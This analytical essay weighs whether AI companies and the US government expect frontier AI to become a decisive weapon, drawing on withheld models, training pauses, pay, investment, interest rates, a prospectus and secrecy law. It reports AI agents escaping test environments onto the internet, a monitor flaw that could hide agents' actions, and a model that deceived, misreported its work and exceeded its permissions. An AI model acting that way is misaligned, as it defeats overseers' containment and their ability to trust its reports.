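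The post's author was also puzzled that OpenAI could raise $40 billion to build AGI when several governments could probably steal the result. One answer is that stealing a model's files doesn't give a foreign state the company's data centres, staff or customers, so the company can keep earning money from the model. Investors who think this way are valuing a product, whereas the same theft would be ruinous to someone who wanted sole possession of a weapon.

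### What the locks show

Security up to SL3 is only weak evidence that a laboratory expects a superweapon, since it would want that protection against criminals and competitors anyway. Because RAND thinks a company cannot reach SL5 alone, not having it is also only weak evidence that a laboratory doesn't expect one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory expecting a superweapon would have SL5 with probability 0.02 and any other laboratory would never have it. The absence of SL5 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which lowers an observer's probability that the laboratory expects a superweapon from 20% to about 19.7%.

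Preparation is better evidence of what a laboratory believes, because a laboratory can start preparing without the state's permission. One that believed in 2024 that it would build a superweapon by 2027 should by now have vetted its key staff, negotiated with chip makers and begun building secure sites. Anthropic's prototypes, which test how much work slows down on an isolated network, are a modest step of this kind. A purely commercial company would have little reason to run such tests unless it hoped to sell to intelligence agencies that use isolated networks or feared what its own models might do. But in May Anthropic postponed the prototypes by four and a half months so that staff could first deal with more ordinary weaknesses.

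Even a laboratory that takes the danger seriously could reasonably choose weak defences if it has competitors. Aschenbrenner calls the problem a tragedy of the commons. A 10% slowdown from tighter security might be worthwhile for the country but too damaging for a company that accepts it alone. Weak defences may therefore reflect competition rather than disbelief in the danger. Competition would be a poor explanation if a laboratory moved its main research onto an isolated network and accepted the slower pace for years while its rivals overtook it.

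## Do the laboratories hold back models they call dangerous?

A laboratory that refuses to sell a finished model loses revenue and may lose customers to a competitor, whereas tighter security hardly affects its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld finished models in 2026, and both also delayed training new ones. Most of the delays lasted only weeks, though, and the companies often held back particular abilities rather than whole models.

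### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human researchers. The company gave about 50 organisations access to it through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, whose job was to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, according to Quartz (2026).

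By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards before joining. It wanted to sell Mythos-level models to everyone, but only with safeguards that would stop attackers without obstructing defenders. As far as it knew, no developer had such safeguards. It expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months.

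Within months Anthropic was selling most of what it had withheld. Anyone can buy its Claude Fable models, which have safeguards that block or limit their performance in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, though only vetted organisations get the Mythos version. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so an ordinary customer loses very little. Security teams and life scientists can apply to buy the Mythos version. Withholding Mythos may have been expensive in the spring, but by the autumn it cost Anthropic little beyond sales to security and biology customers who had not passed its checks.

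### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

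After a short delay, Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated it Critical, the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, with plans to extend them to more defenders later, and gave other customers a more guarded model. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

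### Pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped some training after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems in July. It disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, while smaller runs continued.

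OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors, or roughly one extra chip for every five running a monitored model. The company will need this extra compute for as long as it monitors, whereas the pause lasted two weeks.

On 20 September another agent in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Monitors flagged this after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and barred its staff from running them with tools. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

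During those 11 days OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, and the company repaired the flaws they had used. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

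On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Anthropic still used GPT-6 Astra in a later comparison of Mythos 5.2 with its rivals, so OpenAI seems not to have replaced the older model.

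Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing *pretraining* of its next model, the first long stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. The company wanted at least six more weeks to protect its weights and improve *alignment*, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to this work and denied that any particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though customers kept the models they already had.

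| What the company held back | Start | End, or latest known position | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general sale of Claude Mythos | April 2026 | Vetted organisations only; Fable on general sale | Misuse by attackers |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After the July incident | Resumed after two weeks | Agents acting without authorisation |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | On hold by 18 August | Resumed 28 August | Agents acting without authorisation |
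| OpenAI: Astra's advanced cyber features | 3 September | Testers first, then more defenders | Misuse by attackers |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September | Resumed 1 October | An agent's escape onto the internet |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No release known | Deception and exceeding its permissions |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November | Planned for January 2027 | Theft of weights; alignment |

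### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to commit the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections, which could have required a longer pause. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

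The argument for dropping such a pledge is that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. Fudan University summarises a report that makes this case and proposes a conditional pause instead, in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries would stop together and check that the others had stopped. But the argument reveals little about what a company expects from AI, because it would persuade a laboratory afraid of losing customers to OpenAI as well as one afraid of a Chinese superweapon.

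Anthropic later delayed its next model even without the pledge, but it chose the length of the delay itself and could announce a restart date at the same time. Under the old pledge, it would have had to wait until its protections were adequate, even if competitors overtook it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still says that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when Anthropic is breaking the promise.

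### Appeals to slow down

According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing committed neither them nor their employers to anything.

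Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that this did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Only the first step committed Anthropic to anything, because the other two depended on competitors and governments.

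OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. xAI head Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no promises. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Meta head Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported his reply in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

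Both laboratories did let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz found that by December neither was giving them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property. Admitting evaluators at all puts trade secrets at real risk, but the companies limited that risk when they carried out the promise.

Lobbying is another reason for caution. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what the companies ask for in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company that wanted every laboratory to slow down would have reason to welcome such audits, since they would bind its competitors too.

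In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". This time, though, he announced the delayed pretraining and a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to help research future ones.

### Misuse, loss of control or a decisive weapon

The companies could have held models back because they feared what criminals would do with them, what the models might do by themselves, or what a rival state would gain. A company would act differently depending on which of these it feared.

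Fear of misuse explains Project Glasswing and the limits on Astra's cyber features. Both companies chose customers who defended important software and kept selling the rest of the model. That fear does not explain a pause in training, because customers cannot misuse an unreleased model.

The training pauses seem to come from fear of losing control. In September OpenAI also stopped its own staff from running its best models with tools. A company that considered AI a weapon but trusted itself to handle it would have kept the models off the market and used them internally as fast as possible. Statements by people inside the laboratories also fit this explanation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance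 that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned rather than contribute to the race, which is stronger evidence of belief than signing a letter.

Evidence that the companies expected a decisive weapon is much weaker. A state that wanted Mythos as a weapon would keep the flaws it found secret, because an attack stops working once the victim repairs the flaw. Anthropic instead helped about 200 organisations in many countries find and repair flaws. It also expected competitors to catch up within a year, which would be strange if it thought the first holder could dominate everyone else. Suppose an observer considers it equally likely that Anthropic sees Mythos as a superweapon and as a dangerous but not decisive tool. If the company would share it so widely with probability 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second (both figures invented), the observer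 should lower the chance that Anthropic sees Mythos as a superweapon to 25%.

These acts concern the models of 2026, and Amodei expects later ones to be more capable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he took Mythos as a sign that models had become tools of strategic importance to nations. He opposes a pause partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead, and that he supports stricter chip controls and protection against theft. For someone who holds this view, fear of a rival's superweapon is a reason to keep building. Short pauses might therefore reflect the expectation of a decisive weapon, though they could also reflect a wish to keep customers.

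The 14-day wait is similarly ambiguous. If AI sped up research tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of 140 days of progress at today's speed by waiting. If AI speeds up research only slightly, Anthropic loses very little. A company that privately doubts that AI will soon transform research can therefore adopt the rule without giving up much, so the rule is not strong evidence that Anthropic expects such a speed-up.

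### Other reasons to wait

Legal liability could explain some of this caution. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue. A company that kept training without changing anything would look negligent in court. A laboratory that sold a hacking tool to any buyer could expect lawsuits after the first serious attack. Liability explains the pauses after incidents better than it explains Anthropic's November delay, which the company says did not follow an incident.

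Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its capability to customers and investors. Glasswing gave Anthropic close working relationships with some of the world's largest companies, which may later buy its products. GPT-6.1 Astra is a less flattering case, because OpenAI had to admit that its newest model misled users. But a model that misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have shelved it even if it had not feared a disaster.

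A shortage of chips doesn't explain much about Glasswing, though it could make it convenient to have fewer customers. A company rationing scarce chips would normally raise its prices, but Anthropic gave away use of the model and chose partners by the importance of their software. A shortage also doesn't explain the September pause, which left OpenAI unable to use some of its best models for its own research.

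Share offerings give a stronger reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A leader benefits if everyone agrees to slow down, because its rivals then have less chance to overtake it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of the September essay, though he accepts Amodei's worries as sincere.

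This motive fits the September appeal better than the November delay. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading on 19 November, too late to help sell them in the offering. By then the company had public shareholders, who would bear the cost of what Amodei called "costly delays". He still had reason to protect Anthropic's reputation for caution, which he says helps it recruit, but he could have done that with another essay and started training on time.

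## What do pay offers and investment show about expectations?

Anyone who pays $100 million for one employee or $100 billion for data centres expects a great deal in return. But that return could be profit or power, and most of this spending would look the same whichever they expected.

### The bidding for researchers

Meta started the bidding for AI researchers in the summer of 2025, after developers responded poorly to its Llama 4 models. It paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose head, Alexandr Wang, left to run a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg then approached researchers at OpenAI, Google, Apple and smaller firms, often in person. Meta and Scale AI announced their deal publicly, but nearly everything known about offers to individual researchers comes from a competitor or from unnamed people who talked to The New York Times, Bloomberg and The Wall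 Street Journal.

| Who received the offer | Reported package | Reported form and conditions | How reliable is the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several OpenAI employees | Signing bonuses of $100 million | None reported | Claim by Sam Altman, which Meta disputed |
| Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old start-up founder | About $250 million over four years | Cash and shares, with up to $100 million in the first year | The New York Times, from unnamed sources |
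| Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on AI models | More than $200 million over several years | Mostly shares; he had to stay for years, and part depended on Meta's share price | Bloomberg, from unnamed sources |
| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion over six years | Depended on bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price | The Wall Street Journal, from unnamed sources; Meta called the description inaccurate |

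Altman's claim that Meta offered $100 million bonuses is the weakest, because he was trying to keep his staff and had a reason to make Meta look desperate. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few people in senior roles had received offers of that size, and that these were not simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, called the $100 million bonus "fake news". Tulloch turned Meta down, then joined two months later on terms that neither side has published.

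OpenAI responded by paying special bonuses to many of its researchers and engineers, and in December 2025 it dropped a rule that new employees had to stay six months before they earned any shares. Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025 that Anthropic would not match individual offers, because it would be unfair to equally good colleagues whom Zuckerberg had not called. Amodei talks about the strategic stakes of AI more than most company heads, so a company's willingness to bid for staff does not seem to closely match how strategically important its head thinks AI is.

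Making pay conditional on staying did not always keep employees. The Information reported in February 2026 that Pang was leaving Meta for OpenAI after about seven months. When Anthropic went public, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

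### What a researcher has to add

Take a firm that spends $50 billion a year on compute, a fifth of it on training and experiments. It offers a researcher $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year. The researcher pays for himself if his ideas save

$62.5 million / $10 billion = 0.625%

of the compute used for training and experiments. If methods keep improving threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a firm whose methods are *t* years ahead of where they would otherwise be needs only 1/3^*t* of the compute for the same result. Saving 0.625% therefore means staying about two days ahead.

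If nine out of ten such recruits contribute nothing, the tenth has to save 6.25% of the research compute to justify all ten offers, which means keeping the firm three weeks ahead. That is a lot to expect from one person, but not absurd, and the calculation leaves out any extra sales from a better model.

Large compute budgets are the main reason for nine-figure pay offers. In 2015, when compute budgets were smaller, an equally gifted researcher with the same idea could have saved a laboratory perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. Competition also raises pay. The Manhattan Project paid its scientists roughly what universities had paid them, because no one else was bidding for people who understood plutonium. So we should expect nine-figure packages when several rich companies sell similar products and each can apply a small improvement to all its chips at once.

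How companies hire is more informative than how much they pay. Seven of the eleven recruits Zuckerberg named in his first memo about the new group had earned their first degrees in China. Pang worked for Apple, Meta and OpenAI within a year, and each new employer must have learned something about how the previous one built its models. A laboratory that expected AI to become a superweapon would worry about where such people went next, and a government that expected this would stop companies from getting each other's most important secrets by hiring the people who know them. Washington made no visible attempt to do so.

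### Capital spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). These sums equal about 1.3% of American GDP in 2025 and a little over 2% in 2026. They are only a rough measure of AI investment, because they include warehouses, ordinary cloud services and buildings abroad, and omit every other company.

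| Investment | Approximate share of the country's GDP |
|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | 7% |
| American railways, 1880s | 6% |
| American telecommunications, around 2000 | 1% |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Four American technology companies, 2025 | 1.3% |
| The same four companies, plans for 2026 | A little over 2% |

The British figure comes from the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, and the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated the American ones for railways and telecommunications. Statistics for the 19th century are uncertain, but the railway booms were clearly larger than today's AI spending relative to the economy. Investors paid for them because they expected passengers and freight. Many British shareholders lost heavily, so large investment also does not show that the investors were right. Relative to the economy, the AI boom is already several times the size of the Manhattan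 Project, but companies have spent even more on technology that nobody thought was a superweapon.

On a podcast in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta ran a greater risk by building too slowly and being out of position when superintelligence arrived. He evidently takes superintelligence seriously, but the technology he feared missing was one that would make new products and wealth possible.

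A firm's contracts also indicate how long it expects the present market to last. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business on terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, so the company plainly expects its sales to keep growing very fast.

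Only $69.8 billion of this, or 8%, is due within 12 months. A buyer who expected a decisive contest in 2027 would have little use for chips promised for 2035. The dates are only moderate evidence of a commercial outlook, though, because suppliers often demand long contracts before they will build capacity, so such a buyer might sign anyway.

### What interest rates reveal

Company heads may be unusually optimistic. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked instead at the expectations of everyone who lends or borrows money. Their essay *AGI and the EMH* (2023), and the later paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, start from the idea that people save less when they expect to be much richer, because extra money will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead also save less. In both cases borrowers have to offer lenders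 more, which raises the *real interest rate*, the rate after inflation.

The standard formula, with a term added for extinction, is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, *δ* is the yearly probability of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1, growth is 2% and extinction is out of the question, the rate is 3%. If everyone became certain of 30% growth, the authors' threshold for transformative AI that goes well, it would be 31%.

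Real rates were far below that in early 2023, when a 30-year inflation-protected American government bond yielded about 1.5%. Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about 30 years. They supported the theory with data from many countries showing that real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth.

The method is better at ruling out near-certainty than at detecting a serious possibility. Suppose investors give transformative AI a probability *p* of arriving in time to make the repayment of a 30-year bond nearly worthless to them, because they will be either enormously rich or dead. The bond's price then falls by the fraction *p*, and its yearly yield rises by about

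−ln(1 − *p*) / 30.

A 20% probability of transformative AI adds 0.7 percentage points to yields, a 50% probability adds 2.3 points, and a 95% probability adds 10 points. Ordinary changes in government borrowing can also move yields by 0.7 points, so the market could look normal even if everyone in it thought transformative AI was 20% likely.

Other objections concern the investors. A fund that expects high rates in ten years may lose money and clients long before it is proved right. People who fear that AI will take their wages might save more, which would push rates down. The investors who set bond prices may also not have thought hard about AI.

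Yields have since risen, with the 30-year inflation-protected yield at around 2.5% in late 2025. If AI alone had caused the extra percentage point, the formula above would imply a probability of about 26%, but large government deficits and central banks' bond sales are likelier causes. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested investors' expectations more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They found that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. If new models had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was close, yields should have risen.

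The method has a more basic limit as a test of whether investors expect a superweapon, because a weapon that let one country coerce another need not produce 30% growth or kill everyone. Investors could expect such a weapon without interest rates rising as the formula predicts. Low rates count against the belief that AI will soon transform the whole world economy, but they count against strategic dominance only for people who expect it to accompany that transformation.

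### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft of the registration statement (S-1) for its share offering, and it published the document on 26 October. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, and it raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This was the largest offering on record. The shares closed the next day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

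Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses from a company that misstated or omitted a material fact in its registration statement, without proving that it meant to deceive. This liability makes some parts of a prospectus more credible than others. A company can be liable for omitting a danger but risks almost nothing by listing an improbable one. So a warning in the risk section shows that lawyers thought the danger worth mentioning, but gives little evidence of how likely the directors think it is.

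Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, compared with 38 pages in the filing from SpaceX, which also builds frontier models. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of AI systems acting harmfully without human intervention. It also named nation-states among those who might break into its systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

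The closest Anthropic's S-1 filing came to describing a superweapon was a warning, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, that AI "deployed at scale" could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, and so "destabilize the geopolitical order". This danger arises from widespread use, but Anthropic's roadmap refers more directly to systems that could disrupt the balance of power as soon as early 2027. Nolan also cites Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays the danger down so that Anthropic will sound like a normal company.

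Government control is a more concrete risk, and Anthropic had already experienced it. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the federal ban on its models, the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and export restrictions that led it to switch off two models for all customers in June, and warned that similar actions could recur. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed that the Pentagon had suggested using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to drop limits on military use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* had described the same threat earlier. These warnings are better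 evidence than the ones about extinction because they describe actions that officials had already taken or threatened.

Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks in Anthropic's filing, whereas Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the company may have left out the risk that Washington would take control. The US Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays just compensation. Anthropic's founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes, and a trust holds another that elects most of the board. Neither share carries any claim on profits. Porcaro argues that the government might control the company for far less than the $1.4 trillion Anthropic hoped to be worth if it took only those two shares. He expects lawsuits over the price and over whether a president could act without Congress, and considers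 a seizure unlikely soon.

People who bought shares in AI companies apparently did not expect AI to become a superweapon. An investor who did should worry about a state monopoly like the one Congress created for atomic energy. Investors might accept that risk if they expected full compensation, but the simpler explanation seems to be that most of them thought they were investing in a fast-growing software company.

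### Spending that sales could not repay

The clearest sign that a company expected strategic dominance would be spending far more than it could hope to recover from customers, as the Manhattan Project did every month. According to The Tech Portal's report on the amended prospectus, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares to the public. A shortage of chips may have kept it from spending faster, but Amodei gave another reason in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses" could be a year or two away, but he still limited his purchases of compute because misjudging revenue growth by one year could bankrupt the company. This is the strongest evidence here that commercial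 risk limits how much a laboratory will spend because of its forecast.

Anthropic also let competitors invest in it. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, joined five other technology companies in buying $26 billion of shares privately, and Google already held a stake worth more than $100 billion. Selling shares to a rival makes more sense for a company that needs chips and capital than for one that hopes to win a decisive race. Going public also obliges Anthropic to publish its accounts every quarter, which would make a secret programme harder to hide.

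The evidence that AI laboratories expect a superweapon is weaker. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan in Anthropic's filing as "closing the loop", meaning that Claude would build its own successors, a process that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect to produce a decisive lead. But he finds a commercial reason for the plan in the filing, which is that Anthropic believes it will otherwise lose to its rivals. The founders' special share carries votes but no profits, which looks like a bet on power, but founders of other technology companies have also held extra votes. Zuckerberg holds about 13% of Meta's shares and 61% of the votes, and Google's founders arranged extra votes for themselves in 2004, long before either company was building anything that people called a superweapon.

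## Why is frontier AI research not classified?

No American law makes Anthropic's research secret, so the company can sell its shares to the public and decide for itself what to reveal about Claude. Congress made research on atomic weapons secret in 1946 but has done nothing similar for AI, which looks like evidence that Washington does not expect AI to become a superweapon. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the government could have classified AI research if it had wanted to.

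### What an official may classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the ordinary rules for classification. An official with the authority to classify may do so only if the government owns the information, produced it, had it produced, or controls it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or scientific matters relating to national security. The official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage.

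A new method for training frontier models might well meet the order's requirements on category and damage, but it does not meet the requirement on ownership. OpenAI developed Astra with its own money, so any new method it used to train Astra belongs to OpenAI. Seeing the method does not give the government "control" of it, because the order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information. If the Pentagon paid a laboratory to develop a targeting system, officials could classify that work. They can also classify the results of NSA tests on a commercial model, because the NSA produced them, but the model itself stays unclassified and on sale.

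The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified without any official having to decide, no matter who had the idea. In 2001 the Department of Energy used the act to classify parts of SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers that an Australian company had developed privately.

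Courts have never settled whether the government may silence private citizens in this way. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, which a journalist had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for about six months. The government then dropped the case because a newspaper had printed a letter containing much the same information, so the appeals court never ruled on the constitutional question.

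AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. That act would arguably make a new warhead design secret as soon as a model produced it, but it would not make the method for training the model secret.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private work. Defence agencies inspect patent applications, and if one of them considers an invention dangerous to publish, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret. The order lasts a year, the agency can renew it, and an inventor who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. But the act covers only inventions for which someone seeks a patent, so it doesn't apply to a training method that a laboratory simply keeps secret.

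| Law | What it makes secret | Does it reach private work? | Effect on a laboratory's training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Information that the government owns, produces or controls | No | None, unless the laboratory did the work for the government |
| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons and nuclear material | Yes, from the moment of creation | None |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Yes | None, unless the laboratory applies for a patent |

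### The NSA and the cryptographers

The government has tried before to restrain private research that it considered important to national security. Until the 1970s the NSA had little competition in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a public channel.

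In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in a letter that researchers who presented cryptography papers at its international meetings might be breaking arms export law. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own. That October Hellman presented two such papers himself, in place of his student co-authors, because a prosecution would have hurt them more than him.

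The NSA then tried using patent secrecy orders. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep a cipher device secret, and gave the same order to the inventors of a cheap voice scrambler. Universities and newspapers protested, and the office lifted both orders within months. In 1987 it imposed an order on three Israeli researchers who had already described their invention at conferences, and soon withdrew that order too.

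Between these attempts, NSA director Bobby Inman looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group of university and NSA members recommended that authors send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. This resembled the review committee that physicists set up in 1940. Unlike the physicists, though, many cryptographers did not believe in the danger, and some never sent the NSA anything.

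Export law was the US government's last means of restricting the spread of encryption. In 1992 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that computer code is speech and that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore left no binding precedent, although another appeals court held in 2000 that the constitution protects code as speech.

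A laboratory could cite these cases if the government tried to stop it from publishing a paper. They would help less if the government tried to stop it from publishing a finished model, because a court might not treat a trillion weights that nobody can read as speech.

GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, kept its cryptography secret, with little benefit. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician there, found essentially the method that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1977 and that still protects much of the internet. GCHQ did not admit this until 1997. The NSA still cared about codes, but it stopped trying to control academic papers because its legal powers were weak and other people kept making the same discoveries.

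### Obstacles to secrecy

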